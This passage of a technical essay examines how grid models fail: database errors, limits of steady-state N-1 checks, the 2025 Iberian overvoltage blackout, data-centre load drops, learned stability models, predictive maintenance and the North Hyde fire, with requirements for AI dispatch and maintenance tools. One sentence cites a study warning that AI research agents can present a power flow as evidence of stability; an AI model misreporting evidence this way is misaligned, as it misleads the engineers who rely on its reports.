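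Separate records are harder to obtain because companies often copy one database into several systems. *Identifying Common Errors in Distribution System Models* (Blakely, Reno and Peppanen) compared the records of a real feeder serving about 1,000 customers with 486 days of meter data and street photographs. The records put one transformer on phase C, but a photograph showed it connected to phase B. Another transformer was missing from the records, and about 40 customers had no matching location.

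The photographs were useful because they didn't depend on the company's database. Blakely and colleagues call manual correction "prohibitively expensive and time-consuming" because crews would have to inspect every section of the network. Comparing voltage patterns between customers is cheaper and can show crews where to look, but it gives only a likely answer, which someone may still need to confirm.

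A second organisation's review of the data does not make the record independent. Utility Dive reported that MISO had submitted mismatched data for NERC's 2024 long-term reliability assessment, which overstated the risk of an energy shortage. Neither MISO nor the regional body that collects and vets the data noticed the error. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* summarises an earlier case in which MISO itself found and reported a wrong control setting in its network model that had weakened its ability to predict conditions after a contingency.

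Keeping separate models creates extra work. EPRI Journal (2016) describes engineers spending valuable time finding out whether a discrepancy came from a wrong model, a wrong assumption or a difference between programs. EPRI's solution was a single master model for all the company's tools. That removes many copying errors, but a wrong entry then reaches every tool, and there is no second model to compare it with. A reasonable compromise is to keep the master model and check the entries that matter most for a planned outage against an independent source, such as a recent field report.

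Checking one copy of a model against another is still worthwhile. After a translation error in a new model disrupted one company's automatic generator control, PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2023) recommended comparing all the databases field by field, including fields that had caused no trouble before. Such a comparison can catch a rating that changed during the transfer, but not one that was wrong in the original.

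### Separate software

A second program protects against faults in the first. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a company whose state estimator failed when two data links gave contradictory information. The company switched to a calculation using line outage distribution factors and asked its reliability coordinator to watch for contingencies. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) reports that another estimator failed for 37 minutes, which also stopped the contingency analysis, but the reliability coordinator's estimator was still working.

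FirstEnergy's backup server did not provide this protection, because it ran the same stalled program. Separately written programs are better, but they can still share mistakes. Xia cites a 1986 experiment in which independently developed versions of a program failed together more often than would be expected by chance. The programmers may, for instance, have misunderstood the same difficult case.

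The operator has to pay for a second program, train staff to use it and keep its model up to date. A simple backup based on outage factors is cheaper, but it omits voltage. Even a full AC program will make the same mistake as the first program if it receives the same wrong switch position, so agreement between the two should not count as independent evidence that the data are correct.

### Comparing the prediction with the grid

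The grid's response can reveal errors that every database shares. After a blackout in the western United States in August 1996, the Bonneville Power Administration simulated the event, but its models could not reproduce the voltage changes that had led to it. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) explains that western power plants then had to undergo performance tests, with updates every five years. In 1999 Bonneville also began recording how several generators responded to real disturbances, to compare their behaviour with its models.

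NERC's *Reliability Standard MOD-033-1*, the first version of a standard on model validation, required planners to compare their power flow model with the actual grid at least once every 24 months. These comparisons can reveal a lasting error in the model, but they are too infrequent to catch a switch that someone recorded wrongly this morning.

An operator can make the same comparison for a single plan by recording the predicted flows before acting and measuring the actual flows afterwards. In the triangle with 100 MW of demand at both B and C, the meters could not show whether line B–C was in service. Suppose the operator raises generation at C by 30 MW and lowers it at A by the same amount. If B–C is in service, the flow should fall to 80 MW on A–C and 90 MW on A–B. If B–C is out, the flow will be 70 MW on A–C and 100 MW on A–B, which would reveal the error before A–C fails and blacks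 out C.

The step has to be large enough to show up above normal variation in the readings, but small enough to be safe if the model is wrong. When phase labels were wrong, most of the unsafe requests that still passed Xia's checks had gone through the smaller, quarter-size trial, where the typical discrepancy was only about twice the measurement noise. The trial can also break a limit, although this happened in only 0.1% of Xia's simulations with wrong phase labels.

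Switching is harder to test this way, because an operator cannot partly open a line. The operator can still compare the flows with the prediction right after opening the line and, if they differ, close it again before the crew earths it. This works only if someone has time to act before the grid fails. At Landesbergen in 2006, the line tripped two seconds after the dispatchers connected the busbars.

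## What a steady-state N-1 check leaves out

An N-1 check compares the grid before a failure with the grid after it has settled, and assumes that the grid can get from one state to the other. In the seconds between, generators swing against each other, voltages can overshoot, and relays and inverter controls react faster than any person could. The day before Turkey's 2015 blackout, the grid operator's studies found no N-1 violations, but the operator had not studied whether its generators would stay synchronized. Spain and Portugal also blacked out in 2025 after studies had found their grids N-1 secure.

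### Between two steady states

The power that flows between two parts of an AC grid depends on the angle δ between their voltages:

> P = Pₘₐₓ sin δ

Pₘₐₓ is larger when the voltage is high and the impedance between the two parts is low. If a turbine supplies more power than its generator can send out, the surplus speeds up the rotor and the angle grows:

> M × (acceleration of δ) = Pₜ − Pₘₐₓ sin δ

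where M depends on the rotor's inertia and Pₜ is the turbine's power.

Suppose bus C in the earlier triangle is the edge of a much larger grid, and the three lines together could carry at most 900 MW from A to C. A sends 240 MW, which requires an angle of about 15 degrees. If line A–C opens, the maximum falls to 300 MW, and the same 240 MW requires about 53 degrees. If the emergency ratings are 250 MW, the plan passes N-1.

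But the rotor at A doesn't stop at 53 degrees. Without damping, it overshoots to about 117 degrees before swinging back. Beyond 127 degrees, the generator could no longer send out all of its turbine's power, so it would speed up again and fall out of step with the grid. Under the plan, the generator stays in step if the line simply opens. But if a short circuit near A first blocks the generator's output for a tenth of a second, a typical generator gains enough speed to pass 127 degrees. The power flow calculation gives the same result in both cases because it models neither the short circuit nor the swing.

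Smaller swings happen routinely. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, compares the rotors to balls that are joined by elastic strings and bounce when someone cuts one string. Groups of generators in different countries can swing against each other, and many plants have stabilisers to damp the motion. Solar and wind plants connect through inverters, electronic devices whose behaviour depends on their control software. These plants can cause a newer kind of oscillation, and the usual remedies for swinging rotors may not damp it.

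Voltage can also rise quickly. A line both produces and consumes reactive power. When the current falls, the line consumes less but produces about as much, so the voltage goes up. If the voltage reaches a power plant's protection threshold, the plant disconnects, which can reduce the current on the lines further. An ordinary power flow calculation leaves that plant connected unless someone has set the software to remove it.

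### Dynamic simulation and its models

A dynamic simulation follows these events through time. It starts from a solved power flow and applies a disturbance, such as a short circuit that a breaker clears after a tenth of a second. For every few milliseconds of simulated time, the software recalculates the voltages, the forces on each rotor and the response of each controller. If the simulation includes relays, it disconnects equipment whose voltage stays beyond a threshold for the set delay. After 10 or 20 simulated seconds, engineers can see whether the generators stayed in step and the oscillations died away. Some fast inverter behaviour needs electromagnetic transient simulation, a more detailed method that calculates the alternating waveform itself and takes much longer to run.

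Dynamic security assessment runs such simulations for a list of contingencies, starting from the current state of the grid. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes control-room tools of this kind that run every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event or an operator triggers them. Operators who switch equipment in quick succession can make another change before the tool has assessed the last one. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that research agents can mistakenly present a power flow as evidence of stability after a disturbance.

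The simulation needs much more information than a power flow does. For each plant, it needs the inertia, the voltage controller, any stabiliser, the inverter control settings, and the protection thresholds and delays. It also needs to represent how demand reacts to voltage. Plant owners hold most of this information, and they may change a setting without updating the model. Small rooftop systems are often missing from the model.

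Even an official inquiry can struggle to get the data. The expert panel that investigated the 2025 blackout had a legal mandate, but *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports significant difficulty obtaining high-quality data from several Spanish distribution and generation companies. An operator preparing the next day's dispatch has much less time to request it.

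### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut off all demand in mainland Spain and Portugal, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively. Parts of Spain had no power for 16 hours. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind because high voltage drove the cascade. Such blackouts may not stay unusual. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another expert panel had found that overvoltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

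Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that the regional coordination centres found no N-1 violations or incompatible outages in operational planning before the blackout. Digital Substation, a trade publication, describes the grid as N-1 secure in all the operators' coordination calculations on the morning of the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish system operator, concluded that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion".

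But Spain was short of equipment that could control voltage. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, but decided after security assessments in the morning that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. Bialek counts only ten conventional power stations supporting the voltage, few of them in the south-west, where most of the solar and wind power was. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so plants elsewhere were a poor substitute.

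Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence in the panel's 472-page report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 hertz, mostly within Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | Oscillation at 0.2 hertz between Iberia and eastern Europe |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltages rise as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
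| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The panel traced the first oscillation to inverter controls in southern Spain. The second was a well-known swing between the two ends of the continental grid. Spanish and French operators followed a common protocol, reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines in Spain, ten by Bialek's count. Both measures lowered the current on individual lines, so the lines consumed less reactive power and the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations.

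ENTSO-E judged the measures successful in damping the oscillations and noted that voltages stayed within the operating range. EPRI, however, concluded that the plan was relatively ineffective. It estimated that damping during the oscillations was close to zero, meaning the swings were barely dying away. It also counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage control. Iberdrola and Endesa, two electricity companies with power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, and Iberdrola supplied much of the data. The two judgements are partly compatible because the oscillations did subside, but EPRI believes the operators left the underlying cause in place.

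By 12:32 the voltage on the 400 kV grid had settled below 420 kV. Large renewable plants then cut their output by about 500 MW. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their real power. For example, a solar farm producing 100 MW and absorbing 20 megavars would absorb only 10 after its output fell to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. The plants' inverters could have responded to voltage, but Spanish rules did not require it.

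Conventional plants were supposed to do this job. Spanish rules gave each one a reference value for reactive power, which it had to meet at least 75% of the time. The panel found that several large generators had fallen short. Plants that missed the target faced no economic consequence. The rule also did not specify how quickly a plant had to react. Even a compliant plant could therefore have absorbed too little reactive power during the critical minute.

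Shunt reactors could also have absorbed more reactive power, but only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time.

The first large trip is the clearest example of what a steady-state check would miss. When the transformer near Granada disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, according to Gouverneur. That was below both Spain's upper limit of 435 kV and the stricter European limit of 420 kV, so a study of the 400 kV side alone would have shown no problem. EPRI explains that fast changes on the 400 kV side led to overvoltage on the 220 kV side of collector substations like this one, where the protection acted.

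Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so even full compliance guaranteed a margin of 5 kV at most. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips did not comply with the applicable rules. Some protection systems acted instantly, although a short delay would have let a brief voltage spike pass, and some measured the voltage away from the plant's connection point.

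Each trip removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power, and the voltage climbed further. Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts in about 78 seconds, counting small generators that disconnected or reduced output. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for low frequency. Disconnecting customers also unloads the lines, which EPRI notes can make high voltage worse. The direct-current link kept exporting power to France while Spain was running short, because operators had set it to a constant flow during the oscillations.

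The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. More inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. Red Eléctrica responded that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The panel did not assign liability.

A dynamic study the day before might have exposed the danger, but only if it used the real protection settings. If engineers had simulated the loss of 355 MW near Granada and assumed that every other plant would stay connected up to 435 kV, the simulated grid might well have survived. They would also have needed a reason to start the simulation at a minute when 500 MW of generation was ramping down, because contingency lists contain equipment failures, not scheduled reductions in output.

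### Data centres that disconnect together

North American operators have found a similar gap on the demand side. In July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line led about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand to disappear at once. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* explains that the data centres' own protection and controls dropped the demand, while the utility's equipment did not disconnect them. The voltage rose to 1.07 times nominal, and operators removed capacitor banks to bring it down.

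The line fault would have been on an ordinary contingency list, but the data centres' response would not. Suppose the 240 MW of demand at C in the triangle is a group of data centres. If line A–B fails, contingency analysis predicts a flow of 240 MW on A–C. But if the data centres react to the voltage dip by switching to their own backup supply, A–C carries almost no power and the generators at A produce 240 MW too much. The operator then has to deal with high voltage, after preparing for a heavily loaded line and low voltage at C.

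Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) refers to several incidents in 2024 and 2025 in which more than a gigawatt of demand disconnected within seconds, and warns of similar trouble when the demand returns. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) reports that planning studies had not predicted the losses NERC had analysed since 2022.

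On 4 May 2026, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) set out seven actions for what it calls computational loads, which include AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. Planners should find credible contingencies in which the combined loss of such loads would violate planning criteria, and add them to their contingency files. They should also collect each site's protection and uninterruptible power supply settings, and the voltage and delay at which it reconnects. A switch from cryptocurrency mining to AI training should count as a change to the site and trigger a new review.

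The document is a Level 3 alert. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring the recommended actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) set December 2026 as the target for its board to adopt a binding standard.

### What learned stability models can do

Dynamic simulations are slow, which is the main reason to train a machine-learning model to predict their results. Engineers simulate thousands of disturbances, label each case stable or unstable, and train the model to predict the label from the state of the grid beforehand. Other models use the first readings after a fault, or predict how the voltages and angles will change over time. A trained model can give an answer in milliseconds. If each simulation took two minutes of processor time, as in the high-performance computing study of 2025, simulating 9,000 contingencies would take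 five minutes on 3,600 processor cores.

CIGRE's working group considered stability assessment a mature use of AI, but there is less evidence on how well these models work across different grids. Meng and colleagues decline to rank the methods they review because the studies use different tasks, datasets and test cases. They also say that models of dynamic behaviour must be tested against actual responses to disturbances. A model's accuracy on one simulated grid is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate on another.

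A model can also have high overall accuracy and still miss unstable contingencies. If 10 of 1,000 contingencies are unstable, a model that classifies all of them as stable is 99% accurate but misses all ten. A safety case should report the share of unstable contingencies the model misses, preferably for each kind of instability.

The harder problem is that the model learns the simulator's errors. If every simulated plant near Granada stays connected at 418 kV, the model will learn that 418 kV is safe, and more training examples from the same simulator won't correct it. Good results on held-out simulations may also make people less likely to question the plant data behind the model.

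For now, operators could reasonably use the learned model to decide which contingencies to simulate first, and also simulate a random sample of the others. Manoharan's audits work this way for thermal overloads, and operators could adapt them to stability. Such an audit would catch cases where the learned model's predictions differ from the simulator's, but not cases where both are wrong about how the grid behaves.

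### Requirements for an AI dispatch plan

An AI dispatch plan that passes N-1 still needs an AC voltage study that covers both high and low voltage. The study should vary each fixed-power-factor plant's reactive power with its real power and check voltage wherever protection measures it, including the lower-voltage side of transformers. It should use the margin to the voltage at which plants trip, because that margin may be much smaller than the margin to the legal limit.

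The plan also needs a dynamic study of generators moving from the old dispatch to the new one. ENTSO-E found that fast set-point changes by plants at a fixed power factor could alter the voltage about as quickly as switching equipment does. If plants in one area absorb 20 megavars for every 100 MW they produce, a 500 MW reduction removes 100 megavars of absorption. A price-responsive optimiser could easily cause such a reduction, because many solar farms face the same price at once.

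A limit on each plant's ramp rate won't prevent this, since 50 plants that each move by only 10 MW still add up to a 500 MW change. The software that sends out the instructions should also limit the combined change in each area, and hold the next step until measured voltages have settled. This makes dispatch slower and sometimes more expensive. In an emergency, such as a sudden shortage of generation, the operator may have to exceed the limit, so the safety case should specify who can do that and which studies still apply.

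Remedies need the same scrutiny. The operators in April 2025 followed an agreed protocol for oscillations, and an AI assistant that retrieved the right procedure would have recommended the same steps. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) advises other operators to look for unintended consequences of established procedures as their grids change. Before an agent proposes reconnecting a line to damp an oscillation, it should check how this would affect the voltage. If the agent can propose a switching action every few seconds but the security assessment runs every five minutes, the operator needs a rule that makes the agent wait for the next assessment.

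These studies can be no more accurate than their plant models, so someone has to test the plants. NERC recommends testing data centres at full load and no load before they enter normal service, and changing the voltage by 10% in both directions where possible, with the computing equipment installed and running. Power plants need similar tests of their voltage control, and technicians should compare the thresholds and delays set in each relay with those in the model. A certificate that a plant can control voltage is weaker evidence, because the plant may be set to do something else, as the inverters at Spain's solar plants were.

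Field tests are limited too, because nobody can safely push a whole region to 440 kV to see which plants disconnect. Operators therefore also have to learn from real disturbances. The Iberian panel recommended a routine check after every unexpected generator trip in normal operation, and NERC wants fault recorders at large computational loads. If a plant trips at 425 kV on a quiet day when the model predicted it would stay connected, the operator has found a wrong setting before it can contribute to a cascade. Engineers can then look for other plants with the same equipment or settings and add their simultaneous loss to the contingency list.

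Spain had such warnings. EPRI describes repeated voltage violations and frequent disconnections on overvoltage before the day of the blackout. A language model could help by reading trip reports from many companies and grouping those with similar causes, which is slow work for people. It should also search for events that don't count as official incidents. The final report's chapter on violations, reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), notes that the oscillations before the blackout met none of the European incident criteria. Voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, but a voltage incident requires more than 30 seconds.

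## Maintenance recommendations and checks on the equipment

Engineers use contingency analysis to work out what would happen if any given line or transformer failed. In maintenance, they try to find the equipment that is about to fail and repair it before it does. AI can help them find it, but someone still has to act on the warning, and a crew then has to work on equipment that normally operates at lethal voltages.

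### From readings to a decision

Crews can service equipment at fixed intervals (time-based maintenance) or when measurements suggest it is deteriorating (condition-based maintenance). In a large transformer, much of the evidence of deterioration is in the insulating oil. Overheating breaks the oil down into gases such as ethylene, arcing produces acetylene, and moisture weakens the insulation. A model can combine oil and gas samples with temperature, age, load and past faults. For overhead lines, image software can search drone photographs for cracked insulators or rusted fittings.

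The model may output a health score, a ranked list, or a probability of failure within a set time. In 2021 PG&E, a large Californian utility, expanded its use of an algorithm that looks for early signs of deterioration. One aim was to predict failures within 30 days among 900,000 local transformers. Engineers review each prediction, and a crew then checks the transformer on site.

The engineers can repair the equipment, inspect it more closely or defer the work. A ranked list is enough to choose which 50 transformers to inspect this year, but it doesn't show whether the 51st is safe to leave alone.

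### Ranking New York's cables and manholes

Con Edison, New York City's power company, began working with Columbia University in 2004 to predict failures in its underground network. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, by Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, describes models for feeders, the 13 and 27 kV cables that carry power from substations into neighbourhoods, and for manholes, where worn insulation can cause fires and explosions.

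Each model gives a component x a score, which is a weighted sum of its features:

> f(x) = Σⱼ λⱼ hⱼ(x)

A feature h might be the cable's age or its number of past faults. For manholes, the software chooses the weights λ that minimise

> Σₖ ( Σᵢ exp(−[f(xᵢ) − f(xₖ)]) )ᵖ

where i runs over manholes that had a serious event and k over those that did not. A trouble-free manhole adds a lot to the total if it scores above manholes that had events. A large p makes the mistakes at the very top of the list count most, which suits a company that can only afford to visit the top.

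Cleaning the records mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Staff had written "service box" in at least 38 ways, and at first only about half of the cable records matched a manhole.

The feeder model went online in July 2008, and the software rebuilt it every four hours. By then, more than 60% of failures occurred on the 15% of feeders that it ranked worst, up from less than 30% in 2005. Fewer than 1% occurred on the quarter it ranked best.

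For manholes, Rudin and colleagues ran a blind test in the Bronx, predicting the serious events of 2009 without any data from that year. Only 18 of the 27,212 manholes had one:

| Manholes, highest-ranked first | Manholes with a serious event | Inspections per event |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,721 | 8 | 340 |
| Next 2,721 | 2 | 1,360 |
| Remaining 21,770 | 8 | 2,720 |

Suppose a serious event costs $1 million and a $1,000 inspection always prevents it. Inspecting the first group costs $2.7 million and prevents $8 million of damage. Inspecting the second costs another $2.7 million and prevents only $2 million, so the company should stop after the first. Of its 2,721 inspections, 2,713 are false alarms, and ten manholes still catch fire or explode. If a serious event costs $3 million instead, inspecting every manhole in the Bronx is worthwhile. The best cut-off therefore depends heavily on the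 cost of a serious event, which the model doesn't predict.

The test also included too few events to measure the model's accuracy precisely. The model's top tenth included 44% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 69%.

False alarms can do physical harm too. Rudin and colleagues found that feeders were more likely to fail for about six weeks after an outage. They also examined Con Edison's high-voltage tests, which stressed feeders to make weak spots fail under controlled conditions. Feeders tested with direct current did no better than equally weak, untested feeders. Con Edison later switched to alternating-current tests, which did better.

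Reliability improved over the whole period. In the summer of 2002, about one day in five passed without a feeder failure in a given part of the network, and by 2009 it was one in three. However, this comparison cannot separate the effect of the rankings from the effects of other maintenance or the weather.

### Equipment that never got the chance to fail

Con Edison replaced transformers at any sign of trouble, so nobody could find out whether they would have failed. Because of this selection problem, a model can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose 100 transformers have high acetylene readings, and engineers replace 95 of them. They leave the other five in service because further tests look good, and all five survive. The records then contain 100 high readings and no failures, so a model could learn that acetylene is harmless. If the company trusted the model and stopped replacing such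 transformers, some would start to fail.

Repairs can also make a model's predictions unreliable. After a serious event, Con Edison's crews often installed more neutral cables in the manhole. A high share of neutral cables was therefore a sign of past trouble, so Rudin and colleagues could not use it to predict new events. Some of their early models made perfect predictions because wrong timestamps had placed the consequences of a failure before the failure.

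The problem grows once a company acts on a model's warnings, because the maintenance log looks the same after a crew replaces a part whether the warning was correct or false. Technicians can recover some of the missing evidence by opening the parts they remove and recording what they find. A company can also compare treated equipment with similar untreated equipment, as Rudin and colleagues did for the high-voltage tests. Leaving a random sample of flagged parts in service would give better evidence, but is acceptable only where a failure would do little damage.

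### PG&E's monitoring centre

PG&E runs a Continuous Monitoring Center that combines data from several kinds of sensor. One kind picks up radio-frequency signals from weak spots on a line, such as a broken tie wire, according to PG&E's *Minimizing ignition risk*. Others detect small electrical disturbances across 15,000 circuit kilometres, and a machine-learning system called SmartDetect looks for anomalies in smart-meter data, according to the IoT M2M Council's *PG&E monitoring centre prevents wildfires and outages*. Trained experts then review what the models flag and send crews, as T&D World's *PG&E's Continuous Monitoring Center Enhances Grid Safety and Reliability* describes.

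PG&E reports that in 2025 the monitoring intercepted 17 potential ignitions in high fire-risk areas and avoided 12 million minutes of unplanned customer outages. Both figures depend on what would have happened without the repairs, which nobody can observe. PG&E's summary gives no count of false alarms or missed faults, so readers cannot use it to estimate the system's accuracy.

The benefit also looks modest beside PG&E's other gains. Twelve million minutes is about two minutes for each of its roughly 5.5 million electricity accounts. The average customer's annual outage time, excluding major events, fell by 52 minutes in 2025, from 276 to 224. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) says PG&E attributed the drop to milder weather and several new reliability programmes.

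### Known faults that nobody fixed

A detected fault can still cause a failure while its repair waits in a queue. Filsinger Energy Partners reviewed 39 ignitions from 2025 and found two on equipment that already had an open repair tag. One was a fuse that PG&E had tagged 12 days before the ignition. The other was a badly installed clamp with a tag dating from 2021. Staff had reassessed it in the field three years in a row and found no change in its condition each time.

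The monitor also visited 400 structures with open tags, deliberately choosing many old ones. It referred 19 back to PG&E, which raised the priority of five, four of them for expedited repair. All five tags dated from 2019 to 2021. None of the tags from 2024 and 2025 needed a referral. A better detection model would lengthen the queue of open tags unless PG&E also hired more crews or got better at choosing which repairs to do first.

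### The fire at North Hyde

North Hyde is a substation in west London that supplied part of Heathrow airport. National Grid Electricity Transmission (National Grid) owned its three large transformers, which reduced the voltage from 275 kV to 66 kV. In July 2018 technicians took oil samples from the bushings of one transformer, SGT3. A bushing is an insulated connection that carries a conductor through the wall of the transformer's tank.

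One bushing had a moisture reading in the most serious category. National Grid's guidance was that such a reading indicated an imminent fault and that the transformer should stay out of service until staff had replaced the bushing or put other protections in place. Staff recorded the reading in the company's online system, but nobody took the required action. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), describes how the company then missed several chances to notice this.

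In December 2020 National Grid issued a clearer procedure for oil sampling, but did not require staff to check old results against it. It also tried repeatedly to schedule basic maintenance on SGT3:

| Planned start | Why the work did not go ahead |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | National Grid gave priority to higher-risk work |
| October 2022 | A problem arose on SGT1, the transformer next to it |
| September 2024 | A defect at a nearby substation meant that the grid needed North Hyde |
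| May 2025 | National Grid moved the work to November to make better use of its resources |

Basic maintenance did not include sampling the bushings, but NESO considers that staff could have sampled them during the outage. While the work was overdue, technicians surveyed SGT3 every three months for radio interference and hot spots. These surveys could not detect moisture in the bushing, although they might have detected some of its effects. The last survey, in December 2024, raised no concerns.

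SGT3's health score was also reassuring. National Grid had given it 12.7 on a scale from 0 (new) to 100 (end of life). The score left out bushings because they are replaceable. An AI planner that ranked transformers by this score would have put SGT3 near the bottom of its list, however good its algorithm.

At 11:21 p.m. on 20 March 2025, three days before the next survey was due, SGT3 tripped and caught fire. NESO concluded that moisture in the bushing had most likely caused a short circuit, which ignited the oil. The standby transformer switched in automatically and no customer lost power, so the substation met the N-1 rule, which requires it to withstand the loss of one transformer.

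But SGT1 stood beside the fire, without the distance or barrier that newer standards call for. Heat damage tripped its protection 28 minutes later, which also cut off the standby transformer on the same circuit. An N-1 study treats the loss of each transformer as a separate event, so it would not have shown that a fire in one could disable the others.

The outage cut off 71,655 customers. Heathrow had two other supply points, but switching its internal network to them takes 10 to 12 hours, and the airport closed. About 1,300 flights were cancelled, affecting at least 270,000 passengers, according to GB News' *Heathrow fire*.

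Ofgem (2025) opened an investigation into whether National Grid had met its legal duties, and had the company commission an audit. *DNV Independent Asset Audit* (Cliteur, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) found the company's practices broadly good, with no missed repairs among the assets with the worst health indicators. However, staff had taken only 72.8% of bushing oil samples on time, compared with 93.8% of samples from main tanks, because sampling a bushing requires an outage. Repairs prompted by an inspection had no due dates, so the auditors could not tell whether they were late. Ofgem's letter to the company, *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026), asked for a plan to improve bushing tests, follow up deferred work and set target dates.

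National Grid could have prevented this fire without machine learning, by using a simple rule that kept the 2018 reading on a manager's screen until someone recorded a new bushing or a clean sample. AI could still help by searching old records for similar readings that nobody followed up.

### Deferring work and inspecting sooner

Deferral usually needs stronger evidence than early inspection. If an AI tool wrongly recommends an early inspection, the company wastes an outage and exposes a crew to some risk, but it does get a new measurement. If the tool wrongly recommends deferral, the fault keeps growing and nobody learns anything until the next check.

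Suppose an outage to sample a bushing costs £50,000 and a failure like North Hyde costs £50 million. Waiting another year makes financial sense only if it adds less than 0.1% to the chance of failure. To show with 95% confidence from past records that the added risk is that low, a company would need about 3,000 comparable one-year deferrals without a single failure. National Grid had 805 transformers in May 2025, of which 108 were overdue for maintenance. Its own records could not provide that evidence for many years, and the selection problem would still distort them.

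A recent measurement that can detect the failure in question is better evidence for deferring maintenance. A clean oil sample from the bushing would support a deferral, while a thermal image would not, because the bushing can be damp without being hot. The evidence should be stronger still if any of three conditions holds, as all did for SGT3: the equipment has an unresolved warning, earlier deferrals have used up the safety margin, or a failure could spread to the equipment beside it.

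Inspecting sooner needs less justification, but studies must still show that the grid can tolerate the outage. In September 2024 the grid needed North Hyde in service, so postponing the work was reasonable in itself. If the planners had known about the moisture reading, they could have weighed that need against the risk that the transformer would fail anyway.

A deferral should also have an expiry date and a record of the evidence behind it. National Grid could at least find the 2018 reading afterwards, but recording the evidence may be difficult with current AI tools. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read".

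### Before the crew starts work

Once a company decides to repair a line, the crew has to make sure that it is dead. In the United States, the federal workplace rule 29 CFR 1910.269 sets out the steps for transmission and distribution lines:

1. **Isolation.** The employer opens every switch, jumper and tap through which a known source could feed the line, and disables each one if its design allows.
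2. **Tagging.** Tags on the open switches forbid anyone to operate them and warn that people are at work. If a switch has remote or automatic control, the employer also tags the control point.
3. **Testing.** After the control room has given clearance, the crew tests the line with a voltage detector.
4. **Earthing.** The crew connects the line to earth through cables that can carry the full fault current until the protection clears it. They attach the earth end first, then use an insulated tool to attach the other end to the line.

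The crew may treat the line as de-energised only after that. The rule allows work without earths only if fitting them is impracticable or more dangerous, and only if there is no hazard from induced voltage or contact with another live source.

In Great Britain, the Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 set broader duties. They define isolation as a secure separation from every source of electrical energy, and require adequate precautions to stop dead equipment from becoming live during the work. Official guidance adds practical details, such as checking that the voltage detector works before and after the test, because a detector with a flat battery would show every line as dead.

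A control-room display cannot replace these steps. It may show a switch as open when one of its three blades has stuck closed. A customer's generator or battery that the network model leaves out may be feeding the line. A live line running alongside can induce a dangerous voltage even when every switch is open. The display may also correctly show one line as isolated while the crew is standing under another. A detector at the place of work tests the conductor that the crew is about to touch.

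Testing a line for voltage shows only its state at that moment, and someone could close a switch ten minutes later. Earths protect the crew for as long as they stay connected. If the line becomes live, they create a short circuit that trips the protection and, if placed correctly, they keep the voltage across a worker's body low.

An AI prediction that uses the same signals as the display has the same weaknesses. High accuracy would not be enough. Suppose a model is right 99.9% of the time when it reports that a line is dead. A company that relied on it for 20,000 such jobs a year would send about 20 crews to work on live lines.

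The firefighters at North Hyde also had to wait for confirmation on site. Protection had disconnected SGT3 in about 110 milliseconds, and the alarms had reached both NESO and National Grid. The first fire engine arrived at 11:28 p.m. and a National Grid engineer by 11:50, but the brigade could not enter until permits confirmed that the site was electrically safe. Those permits were in place by 6 a.m. The alarms about SGT3 were correct, but they did not show that the rest of the site was safe, and a 22 kV substation there had power again at 12:39 a.m.

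An AI agent that can operate switches needs to obey the tags too. Under the US rule, the employer has to disable the remote control of a tagged switch if the switch's design allows it, and this should block commands from software as well as from staff. The line can return to service only after the crew is clear, the earths and tags have been removed, and the person holding the clearance has released it. If the planning software's estimated finish time is 3 p.m. and the crew is still working then, the line stays out of service.

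## What approval by a human operator adds

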